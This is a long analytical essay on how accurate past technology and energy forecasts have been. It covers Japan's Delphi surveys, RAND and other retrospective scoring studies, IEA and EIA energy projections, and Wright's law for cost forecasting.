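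The life sciences also produced most of the developments that came earlier than forecast. Respondents to the 1992 survey gave dates after 2010 for 46 topics in that field, but the panels judged that 29 of them had been at least partly realized by the end of 2009. Respondents had also given many distant dates in energy and in space, but only one or two topics in each of those fields came early. Yokoo warns that it is risky to relax when experts say a medical advance is a long way off. Many of the early successes in the life sciences were only partial, however, so they may be due as much to loosely worded topics as to fast progress in biology.

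The panels chose a reason for each failure: technical difficulty, social problems, cost, the arrival of an alternative technology, or lack of demand. Technical difficulty was the most common overall and accounted for more than 75% of failures in medicine and health. Cost was a major obstacle, and sometimes the main one, in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. The panels cited social problems and lack of demand more often for the first two surveys, which had more topics with a social side, but these reasons also appeared later. For example, respondents in 1992 expected a practical way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste by 2009, and the panels attributed its absence to social problems.

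Communications had a different pattern. The Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010) attributes about 30% of the communications failures in the fourth and fifth surveys to alternative technologies. One was a worldwide ISDN (digital telephone) network, which respondents expected by 2004. Yet the panels counted many topics about network services as successes, such as a worldwide computer system for booking travel and hotels, which respondents to the 1971 survey expected by 1980. Experts could foresee what people would want from a network without knowing which technology would provide it, and a research funder needs to know both.

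### Cancer, cloning and software

Metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, is a topic that respondents postponed in every survey.

| Survey | Forecast date for preventing metastasis |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |

The surveys from 1982 onwards have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science, and the two groups of respondents disagreed by three or four years. In the 15 years from 1977 to 1992, the forecast date slipped by 14 to 18 years. In the ninth survey, in 2009, respondents expected a drug by 2023 and its general use by 2032. In effect, respondents predicted each time that success was 15 to 20 years away. Anyone who compared the surveys could have noticed this by 1987, several years before the first deadline passed, and concluded that the date carried little information.

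Respondents expected cloning to arrive later than it did. In 1971 they expected a way to produce genetically identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. In the sixth survey, the median forecast for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell, in February 1997, just after respondents had completed the questionnaires.

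The forecast appears to have missed by 18 years, but the error was probably smaller, because the Japanese wording of the topic referred to putting the technique into practical use, and one sheep in a laboratory is not practical use. Still, respondents who knew how close the first success was would surely have given an earlier date. The 1971 survey did better, with a date of 2000, within three years of Dolly. But Yokoo's Japanese article suggests reading that date only as a sign that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run, in which case the respondents deserve little credit for coming so close.

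Yokoo blames the Delphi method for the 2015 date, because a median hides the views of a well-informed minority. This is plausible, but confirming that such a minority existed would require the individual answers. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) describes another case with better evidence. Respondents to a 1986 survey made comments suggesting that high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than earlier superconductors could, might come early. Researchers discovered them a few months later, but the survey's combined results did not show this possibility.

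The software forecast was one of the 100 most important topics in the 1992 survey. Respondents expected that by 2009 better methods of checking programs would let developers write large, error-free software quickly. The panels marked it as unrealized because of technical difficulty. "Error-free" is an absolute standard, which leaves a panel little room for a partial verdict. Another topic in the survey was clarifying the neurobiological basis of human emotion, and almost any good neuroscience research could count towards that. The panels marked it as partly realized, and eight years early. A three-level scale thus tends to favour vaguely worded topics, and a committee that wrote precise ones would get a lower score for the same foresight.

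### What the second questionnaire changed

Japan's organisers expected the second round to bring opinions together, partly through conformity rather than knowledge. In its official summary of the second survey (1977), the Science and Technology Agency explained that people who lacked confidence in their answers would probably side with the majority.

Yokoo and Koshiba measured how experts' answers changed between the two rounds of the tenth survey. In September 2014, 4,309 experts answered a web questionnaire on 932 topics. In October, 1,933 of them, or 45%, answered again. Among those who answered both times, the median forecast date moved by more than a year on 20% to 30% of the topics, and the usual change was a delay of two or three years. The range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed on 40% to 50% of the topics. Opinions on importance, uncertainty and Japan's competitive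 position hardly changed.

In the second round, respondents kept 85% of their dates for when a technology would become technically possible, moved 11% of them closer to the most common answer and moved about 5% further from it. People who had given early dates tended to make them later, and people who had given dates after 2030 tended to bring them forward, sometimes by ten years or more. Forecasts were least stable on topics where few people had answered. Among topics with at least 20 second-round answers, around 80% kept the same median.

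Some of the apparent change between rounds may come from respondents dropping out rather than changing their minds. In earlier surveys, more than 80% of respondents had answered the second questionnaire. In 2014, the first-round answers of people who dropped out and people who stayed differed more, on the whole, than the results of the two rounds did. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore also followed the same respondents through both rounds.

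The dates were also less precise than they look. The first-round median date for technical feasibility was exactly 2020 or 2025 for 607 of 931 topics. The survey was from 2014, so those answers mean little more than "in about five years" and "in about ten years", and a shift of two or three years is small compared with that imprecision.

Yokoo and Koshiba think the first-round answers were slightly optimistic. If so, the second round may have improved them, but a narrower range of answers isn't evidence of accuracy. On the usual schedule, nobody will check the tenth survey until about 2034. NISTEP based its main analysis on the first round to keep the minority views that a second round tends to remove. For the twelfth survey, it again planned to ask every question twice.

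### Checks outside Japan

According to Cuhls, German researchers repeated Japan's fifth survey with German experts about a year later, and about 30% of the topics in the next survey were common to both countries. The realization rate is a weak way to compare the two groups of experts, because the two surveys would get almost the same rate even if the experts gave completely different dates for the same topics. Finding out which country's experts knew more would require comparing both sets of dates with what happened, topic by topic.

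Britain launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994. POST, the British Parliament's science office, describes it as a flagship policy for tying public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life. Fifteen years later, *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the experts' estimates. The programme did not survey the same topics repeatedly, as Japan did, so its results can't show whether experts kept postponing the date they predicted for a technology.

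National surveys also vary in how much respondents learn from one another. In *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022) found that the surveys averaged about 2,000 participants and had up to about 450 items. They differed in how the organisers collected respondents' reasons and presented them between rounds. Belton and colleagues suspect that politics explains some of this, including the need to show that many experts took part. A respondent who sees only the median doesn't learn the reasons behind others' answers, and so has little basis for deciding whether to move towards it.

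Researchers have also checked some much smaller Delphi surveys. In 1987 Frederick Parente asked 50 licensed professionals about 31 possible developments in cognitive rehabilitation therapy, which helps people with impaired memory or thinking. Three decades later he helped check those forecasts in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019).

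A good score on so few forecasts proves little. Suppose a small panel answers 18 yes-or-no questions about the future of its field and gets 13 right, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. The panel therefore probably did better than chance, but 18 forecasts are too few to say by how much, since the result is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 47% to 90%. Coin tossing is also a weak comparison, because people who know nothing about the field can do better by guessing that most things will carry on as before.

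## Which methods and which technologies were forecast best

Japan's realization rates come from a single method, the expert survey. Four other studies allow comparisons between methods, time spans and kinds of technology.

Fye and colleagues tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and time span, affected its accuracy. They used technology forecasts that the Tauri Group had checked for the US Department of Defense. Mullins later applied the same rule to longer-term forecasts and added other subjects, such as population and the economy. The other two studies each looked at forecasts for a single year. Albright checked Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of innovations for 2000, and Kott and Perconti checked forecasts of military technologies for 2020.

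| Study | Forecasts checked | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Right date, within 30% of the time span | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents, on six subjects | The same | 35% |
| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | Average rating by eight judges | About 45% |
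| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Trend extrapolation and expert opinion

Mullins concluded that forecasts based on trends are more accurate than those based on expert opinion. The next table shows the five methods with more than ten forecasts each. Trend extrapolation continues a measured past trend, while qualitative trend analysis relies on judgement about where a trend is heading. Models are sets of equations, for example of the world economy, and scenarios are plausible stories about the future. The last column counts every event that had happened by the time of the check, however early or late. It adds the twelve extreme cases that Mullins had removed back into Mullins's counts.

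| Method | Happened on time | Happened at any date |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | 38 of 80 (48%) | 54 of 80 (68%) |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 (41%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) | 64 of 109 (59%) |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) | 69 of 133 (52%) |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 (16%) | 22 of 61 (36%) |

Mullins calculates that if trend extrapolation and expert opinion were equally good, a gap this large would appear in only about one in 10,000 samples. But the calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, and 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from RAND's 1964 Delphi report. The comparison therefore shows little more than that this report's forecasts were poor.

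For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Forty-two of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14 or 15 completed copies per round.

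The panel on breakthroughs began by listing inventions, which Gordon and Helmer reduced to 49. Panellists then estimated the probability that each would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the chance had reached 50%, and took the median of those years. Because each median date marks an even chance, perfectly calibrated experts would still have been too early about half the time, so the dates should not be judged as firm predictions.

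Some of the dates also changed a lot between rounds. The median for widespread use of personality-control drugs was 2050 in one round and 2000 in the next. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between the two rounds, and they could not tell how much of the change the new wording caused. Their closing description of the world in 1984 already has these drugs in wide use. Mullins's team took "personality-control drugs" to mean mood stabilisers and dated their arrival to 1961, three years before the report came out.

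Many of the statements that Mullins's team checked come from two sections of the report, "The World of 1984" and "The World of 2000". The titles suggest that they describe what the world would contain by those dates, but the team scored them as predictions for those specific years, with a margin of six years either way for 1984. One was that a universal satellite relay system would improve worldwide communication in 1984. The team counted this as a failure because the Intelsat network achieved global coverage in 1969, 15 years early, even though satellites were still improving worldwide communication in 1984. The forecast that rapid mobility would change ground warfare also failed, because helicopters came into wide use in Vietnam from 1965.

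Counting forecasts that came true at any date raises the number of correct ones, but only to 22 of 61. The forecasts that had not come true included a permanent moon base, a crewed flight past Mars and nuclear-powered rockets, all by 1984, and fusion power by 2000. RAND's experts expected several things already under way to take longer than they did, and they were much too optimistic about spectacular projects.

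In Mullins's sample, expert forecasts were the least likely to come true at any date, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of Fye and colleagues that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. The subjects of the forecasts probably matter more than the methods. Gordon and Helmer had asked experts for breakthroughs that were urgently needed, which invites wishful thinking. Many of the trend extrapolations were about city growth, and a growing city usually reaches a given population eventually.

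The high score for trend extrapolation also depends heavily on one of the three documents it comes from. The hit rate was 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 43% for a United Nations study of urban population, and 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture. Without the NASA document, trend extrapolation succeeds 19 times out of 52, or 37%, about the same as models.

Some of the NASA forecasts were not very quantitative either. At least nine came from a list of uses for spacecraft radar, such as mapmaking and forestry, that would be operational "sometime in the next 25 years". These forecasts contain no measured trend, and a use that began in any year from 1975 to 2000 counted as a success. According to the team's notes, each forecast in the document was made by a single person active in the field. These forecasts were therefore also expert opinion, although they were labelled differently,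 and NASA could help make them come true.

Other research does favour quantitative methods. Fye and colleagues found them more accurate, and Mullins cites an older study in which experts who adjusted statistical forecasts made them worse. But most of the older research deals with short-range business forecasts. Extrapolating a trend is probably a better way to predict when a measurable milestone will be reached, but Mullins's figures provide little additional evidence for this.

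### Errors in the table of documents

Mullins also gives a table of results by document, but two of the percentages don't match the counts beside them. RAND's report has 11 successes out of 61, which is 18%, but the table gives 16.4%. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has 4 out of 15, which is 27%, but the table gives 6.7%, about a quarter of the actual rate.

The printed percentages equal 10/61 and 1/15. Both documents used two methods, and it seems somebody counted only the successes of the method listed first. The rows also add up to 431 forecasts instead of 435. Comparing them with the table of methods suggests the missing four were all failures, two from trend extrapolation and two from scenarios. None of this affects the overall rate of 152 out of 435, or 35%.

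### Ten years ahead and thirty years ahead

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 38–39% to 14% for forecasts beyond ten years. Mullins found no such decline among longer forecasts, partly because the scoring rule allows a wider margin of error as the time span grows, which makes distant forecasts easier to get right by luck. The last column below gives the chance that a random guess would succeed under Mullins's assumptions.

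| Time span | Happened on time | Chance for a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 (34%) | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 (33%) | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 (36%) | 23–38% |

Ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as random guessing, while forecasts of more than 20 years did little better than guessing, if at all. Random guessing is a crude baseline, but it does allow for the wider margins. Among events that happened, the average timing error was about three years smaller for ten-year forecasts than for the longest ones, though that difference could be due to chance. So Mullins's data fit the expectation that the distant future is harder to predict, even though the hit rate stays about the same as forecasts get longer.

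The two studies still differ on forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead. Mullins found that 33% of these succeeded. Fye and colleagues' 14% mostly describes the same range, because, according to Kott and Perconti, they removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. The added subjects don't explain the gap, because Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. NASA's two documents, whose forecasts were right 34 times out of 65, may explain much of it. If all of those forecasts were about technology, as seems likely, Mullins's other technology forecasts were right only 13 times out of 63, or 21%.

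Mullins found a clearer difference between subjects. 19% of economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 41% of population forecasts. More than half the economic forecasts came from scenarios, so the effects of subject and method are again hard to separate. But population is easier to forecast, since most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born.

### Computing and other technologies

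Forecasts about computing and information have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies in three of these studies. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were good, compared with at most 50% in any other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

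Muehlhauser lists the forecasts the judges rated best, which included cheap high-capacity communication, "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective defences against ballistic missiles.

Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in military forecasts. The average credit was 0.87 for 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, networks and electronic warfare. It was 0.65 for 43 forecasts about physical ones, such as weapons, armour and vehicles. Of their seven categories, sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that hit targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50. They calculated that a difference as large as the one between the two groups would arise by chance less than once in 200 samples if the groups were equally predictable. If half-true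 forecasts count as failures, the chance rises to about one in 30.

Some of the difference is due to how easy the forecasts were. Two forecasts in the information group required little foresight. One, from a book published in 2000, was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. The other was that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS would track enemy forces. American forces had already used JSTARS, a radar aircraft, in the Gulf War of 1991.

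The lowest-scoring category includes forecasts that contradict each other. One author forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air vehicles by 2020, while two others forecast aircraft with lasers that could shoot down other aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns also conflict. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely true. These four are among only nine forecasts in the category, so its average could not have exceeded 0.78 even if the other five had all been correct. The low score reflects disagreement between the authors as well as poor foresight.

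### Whether visible trends explain the difference

Albright suggested that computing was predictable because its trends were already visible. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and anyone who expected this to continue could see that businesses would buy many of them. The best-known of these trends is Moore's law, the tendency for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, and forecasters had no comparable trend for human hibernation.

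This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In 1968 RCA, an electronics company that made computers, predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 it had about 45 million, more than 200 times as many. RCA saw the same trends as Kahn and Wiener but did not foresee that computers would become small and simple enough for ordinary people. Kahn and Wiener predicted only that business use would be "pervasive", a description that fits almost any large number. If Albright's judges had graded a numerical forecast, computing might not have looked so predictable.

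RAND's experts also saw the early trends in computing, but their forecasts did poorly. They predicted that sophisticated teaching machines would be in general use by 1984, which Mullins's team marked as a failure. They also predicted that automation would extend to "some types of decision making at the management level". Mullins's team marked this as a failure too, because machines were not making top-level decisions by 2015, but that is more than the experts had predicted.

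Direct-fire weapons also have a long, visible trend. In an article for War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Kott shows a combined measure of their performance growing steadily over about 700 years. Yet the forecasts for 2020 did worst in roughly this category. A forecaster could infer from the trend that weapons would become more powerful, but not which device would provide the next improvement, and most of the forecasts were about particular devices, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns.

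Relying on trends does not guarantee accuracy either. The blogger Luu graded the predictions of several well-known futurists and gave only 7% to Ray Kurzweil, who assumes that exponential progress will continue. This is one person's grading, but the score is far below 80%.

The trend explanation seems right for a narrower class of forecasts. A steady fall in cost is good evidence that people will use more of something they already want, such as communication. It is weaker evidence about how much they will use or which device they will buy. Japan's communications experts similarly foresaw many network services but often expected the wrong technology to deliver them. A proper test would sort technologies by whether they had a measured trend when the forecasters wrote, before looking at how accurate the forecasts were. None of the four studies did this, so broad wording remains a serious rival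 explanation for the good record of computing forecasts.

### How 14%, 35% and 76% can all be right

These figures measure different things. The 14% is the chance that a technology forecast made more than ten years ahead got the date roughly right. The 35% comes from applying the same test to a wider range of subjects and a different set of documents. The 76% is the average degree to which the military systems described existed in any advanced country by a deadline 20 to 30 years ahead.

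The strict test of dates accounts for roughly half of the gap between 35% and 76%. Of the 435 forecasts in Mullins's data, 152 (35%) came true on time and 248 (57%) came true at some date before the check. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as partial credit and the choice of forecasts. For example, one of Kott and Perconti's sources was a novel, which contributed to 12 of their 81 statements. A novelist is free to pick the few future weapons that seem most convincing, whereas a government panel may have to cover a whole field.

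Different scoring rules sometimes give similar results. Mullins's team checked 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, including some on population and life expectancy, and found 38% successful. That is fairly close to Albright's 45%, though the samples also differed.

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition. If a forecast has to be more than half true to count as correct, the original counts give 73% (59 of 81). More importantly, the study did not test forecasts of dates, such as a certain weapon entering service in 2040, so a NATO planner cannot apply the 76% to them. For those, the results of Fye and colleagues and of Mullins are a better guide, and they suggest that most dates more than ten years away will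 be wrong.

### What the forecasts left out

All four scores leave out developments that the forecasters missed. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and that they had to concentrate on events that could be extrapolated from the present. To try to get round this, they asked respondents to name urgently needed inventions, and the answers included chemical control of heredity. But respondents could only name inventions they could already imagine, and an invention can be urgently needed without being possible.

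*Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a report by a US government committee under the sociologist William Ogburn, shows that a respectable list can miss a lot. The committee reasoned that an invention takes about 30 years on average to go from its first beginnings to its social effects, so a government that studied young inventions would have time to prepare.

The committee picked out 13 inventions as deserving attention: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb and land steeply, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in trays of nutrient solution). Most came into wide use, though fax machines took decades. Petrol from coal and tray agriculture remained minor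 in the United States. The list would probably score well on Kott and Perconti's scale.

The committee's 1937 report did not include nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, the jet engine or the electronic computer, all of which were in use within about ten years. The committee had different excuses for these omissions. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so the committee could not have listed a fission bomb or reactor. British engineers had demonstrated radar in 1935, but their government kept it secret. Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine in Britain in April 1937, only weeks before the committee reported. Penicillin was the most avoidable omission because Alexander Fleming had published his discovery in 1929, although nobody could yet produce it in useful quantities.

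These cases also did not fit the committee's 30-year rule. Fission went from a laboratory result to the destruction of two cities in less than seven years, because a war made governments willing to spend almost any amount to move quickly. A government relying on the rule would have expected several times as much warning as it got.

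## Forecasts of costs and quantities in energy and climate

Energy agencies publish new projections every year, so researchers can measure how large the errors are and whether the projections tend to be too high or too low. But most of these projections are conditional on assumptions, so when one is wrong, people disagree about whether to blame the forecaster or the assumptions.

### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

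The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes its World Energy Outlook every year. Each edition has several scenarios, and readers have usually treated one as central. The agency called this one the New Policies Scenario until 2018 and now calls it the Stated Policies Scenario.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compares each edition's projection of yearly solar additions with actual additions. Additions are the capacity of new panels, in gigawatts (GW). According to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*, Hoekstra found the projections too low in every year since 2002. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a blog post by one of Hoekstra's colleagues, reports that in each edition the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected roughly flat yearly additions.

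In the 2018 edition, the IEA projected that annual solar additions would fall to about 90 GW by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), nearly seven times the level projected for 2035.

The IEA has since raised its solar projections a great deal. In its 2024 outlook, solar generation quadruples by 2030 and solar becomes the largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). In the 2025 outlook, solar additions average 540 GW a year to 2035 in one scenario and 650 GW in another (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*).

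These averages still imply almost no growth. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) reports that additions rose by about 12% in 2025, so they were about 540 GW in 2024. The lower scenario holds additions at that 2024 level for a decade, although the world passed it in 2025. The higher scenario averages only 7% above the 2025 level.

A plateau may be coming this time. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. But an agency that projects a plateau in every edition will eventually be right, so one correct projection would show little foresight.

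Commercial forecasters made the same error, so official caution can't be the whole explanation. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124–157 GW of new solar in 2021. It later raised this to 160–209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

### The reply that a scenario is not a forecast

*In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, part of the IEA's 2025 Outlook, states that the agency presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". This distinction is sound, since outcomes don't test a scenario if governments adopt stronger policies than it assumes. New subsidies and targets surely explain some of the shortfall.

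They probably don't explain all of it. According to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), researchers at LUT University in Finland compared the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. They looked at both business-as-usual scenarios and ones that aimed for greater sustainability, and even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar. In those scenarios the agency assumed that governments would work hard to cut emissions, yet its model still projected less solar than was actually built, even though governments did less than it assumed. The error more likely lies in the agency's technical estimates of what solar panels would cost or how fast the industry could grow, which are not government decisions.

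The agency's wording doesn't always support its reply either. The 2024 edition called the central scenario "the prevailing direction of travel", which most readers would take as a forecast. In 2025 the agency revived an older Current Policies Scenario, the lower of the two described above, after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. The IEA's *Context and scenario design* describes this scenario as "generally cautious" about how quickly the energy system can take up new technologies. That caution is a judgement about technology, so if solar grows faster than the scenario while policies stay the same, the agency won't be able to attribute the difference to policy changes.

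One way to settle the matter would be to rerun an old version of the model with the policies that governments actually adopted. Outsiders can't easily do this. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes a critic who complained that the agency attributes every error to the scenario not being a forecast and won't let anyone see how the model works.

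The agency does call some of its projections forecasts. In October 2025 it forecast that the world would add nearly 600 GW of solar that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). This was close to the actual 605 GW, but three-quarters of the year had already passed. Its forecast of about 3,600 GW between 2025 and 2030 will be a much better test.

### An agency that scores itself

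The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) regularly publishes checks of its past projections. Its main product, the Annual Energy Outlook, has a Reference case, which assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary ones expire on schedule. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares Reference cases going back to 1994 with what happened, on 31 measures.

For each year, the agency calculates the error of every earlier projection as a percentage of the actual figure, then averages the errors, ignoring their sign. It also reports the share of projections that were too high. The table shows some of the results, with figures for generation covering editions from 2007 onwards.

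| Measure | Average miss | Share of projections too high |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 98% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
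| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |

Consumption was fairly easy to project because people keep cars, appliances and industrial equipment for years, but prices were much harder. The agency's oil price projections mostly stayed near the price at the time of writing. In the 1998 edition they rose from $18 a barrel to $21 by 2008, which was 72% too low. In the 2012 edition they rose from $100 to $112 by 2016, which was nearly three times the actual price even before adjusting for inflation.

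Percentage errors can mislead when the quantity is small. The average percentage misses for coal and solar were similar, but in absolute terms coal's was 513 billion kilowatt-hours and solar's was 38 billion. The average miss for net petroleum imports was 488%, largely because imports fell towards zero and then turned negative. But the forecasts did miss that shift, since every edition from 1998 to 2018 showed the United States as a net importer through 2020, and it became a net exporter in late 2019.

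The agency also publishes the standard deviation of its errors, a measure of their spread, for each number of years ahead. For electricity sales, it grows from 1.6% one year after the first projected year to 8.6% after ten. For oil prices, it is a factor of about 2.2 in either direction after ten years. For solar generation, it shrinks from 14% in the first year to 6% after ten. The smaller spread doesn't mean that distant solar projections were better, because a standard deviation measures how much the errors differ from one another. Projections that are all far too low by a similar percentage will have a small one.

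Projections for 20 of the 31 measures were too high more often than too low, and the agency attributes part of this to the design of the Reference case, which rules out new laws. New laws have tended to reduce the energy used per dollar of output, and the projections overstated that measure 96% of the time. Congress also extended the tax credits for wind and solar several times after the agency had assumed they would expire. The projections suit a legislator who wants to know what will happen if Congress does nothing, but they are a poor guide for an investor who needs a forecast, because Congress usually passes relevant laws within 20 years.

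It is hard to tell whether the reviews have improved the projections. EIA reports that it uses them to modify its model and that it has significantly revised the inputs for renewable energy since 2015. But the average errors have grown since an earlier review, the *AEO Retrospective Review* that covered editions up to 2011. The average error rose from 5.2% to 10.5% for petroleum consumption and from 6.2% to 19.4% for crude oil production. This comparison is unfair to EIA, because by 2022 more of the old editions' long-range projections could be checked, and the boom in shale oil and gas had surprised nearly everyone.

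The earlier review also shows the danger of correcting for a known bias. Up to 2011, 62% of crude oil production projections had been too high. Lowering the next projections in response would have made them less accurate, because production then rose much faster than projected.

EIA's latest review, the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), replaced the tables of errors with charts and a data file. Readers who want an average error must now calculate it themselves, but the data file covers most of the alternative cases since 2005, which EIA publishes to show how uncertain the Reference case is. In some years natural gas production exceeded even the case that assumed unusually plentiful oil and gas. Publishing the numbers also lets readers check the agency's text, which can be wrong. For example, the 2022 review states in one sentence that projections of gas-fired generation were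 higher than the actual figures, but 92% of the projections in its own table were not.

### Wright's law

Forecasters of technology costs often use a rule that Theodore Wright found in 1936 in a study of aircraft manufacturing. Wright's law holds that the cost of making one unit falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. As a formula:

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

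C₀ and Q₀ are today's cost and cumulative production, and C is the cost when cumulative production reaches Q. The exponent b determines how fast the cost falls, since each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative production is 1,024 times larger and the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was.

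The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. The two laws often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year, the technology in the example gets about 10% cheaper each year, so both laws fit equally well. Their forecasts differ when growth changes. If growth slows to 10% a year, cost falls by only about 3% a year under Wright's law, but still by 10% under Moore's law.

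Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found Wright's law and Moore's law about equally good on 51 products and technologies, because cumulative production had usually grown at a steady rate. They used hindcasting, in which they forecast later years from a few years of earlier data, usually five yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

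Lafond and colleagues also calculated how large the errors should be. For the simplest version of Moore's law, the expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of cost, is

K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of the random changes from year to year, t is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is how many yearly changes the forecaster has to learn from. The first term grows because random changes pile up. The second grows because a trend estimated from little data is slightly wrong, and the mistake widens every year. With five past changes, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root, so it is five times larger after ten years than after one. A forecaster who gives ranges of the same width for both is claiming too much in at least one of them.

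However, Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law using the actual later production, so they tested only whether it gives the right cost for a known amount of production. Somebody forecasting the cost of solar panels in 2040 must also forecast how many will have been made by then, and the IEA's record shows that such forecasts can be very wrong. It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost is caused by increased production, since a cheaper product sells more and so more of it is made.

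### Trend models against experts

Mullins's comparison of trends with expert opinion was weak because the experts and the trend-followers had forecast different things. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of forecast on the same six energy technologies, against actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured procedures for getting numerical estimates from specialists, held between 2007 and 2016. The trend forecasts came from four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, using only data from before each forecast.

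Both methods gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the Italian climate research centre CMCC's account of the study. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, so overconfidence is a likely reason for the experts' poor result.

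Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. The study covers at most ten years, during which governments and companies were pushing hard for clean energy and costs fell faster than before in several technologies at once. The six results are therefore closer to one or two independent observations than to six. They are decent evidence that experts' ranges were too narrow, but much weaker evidence that energy forecasts always overestimate costs.

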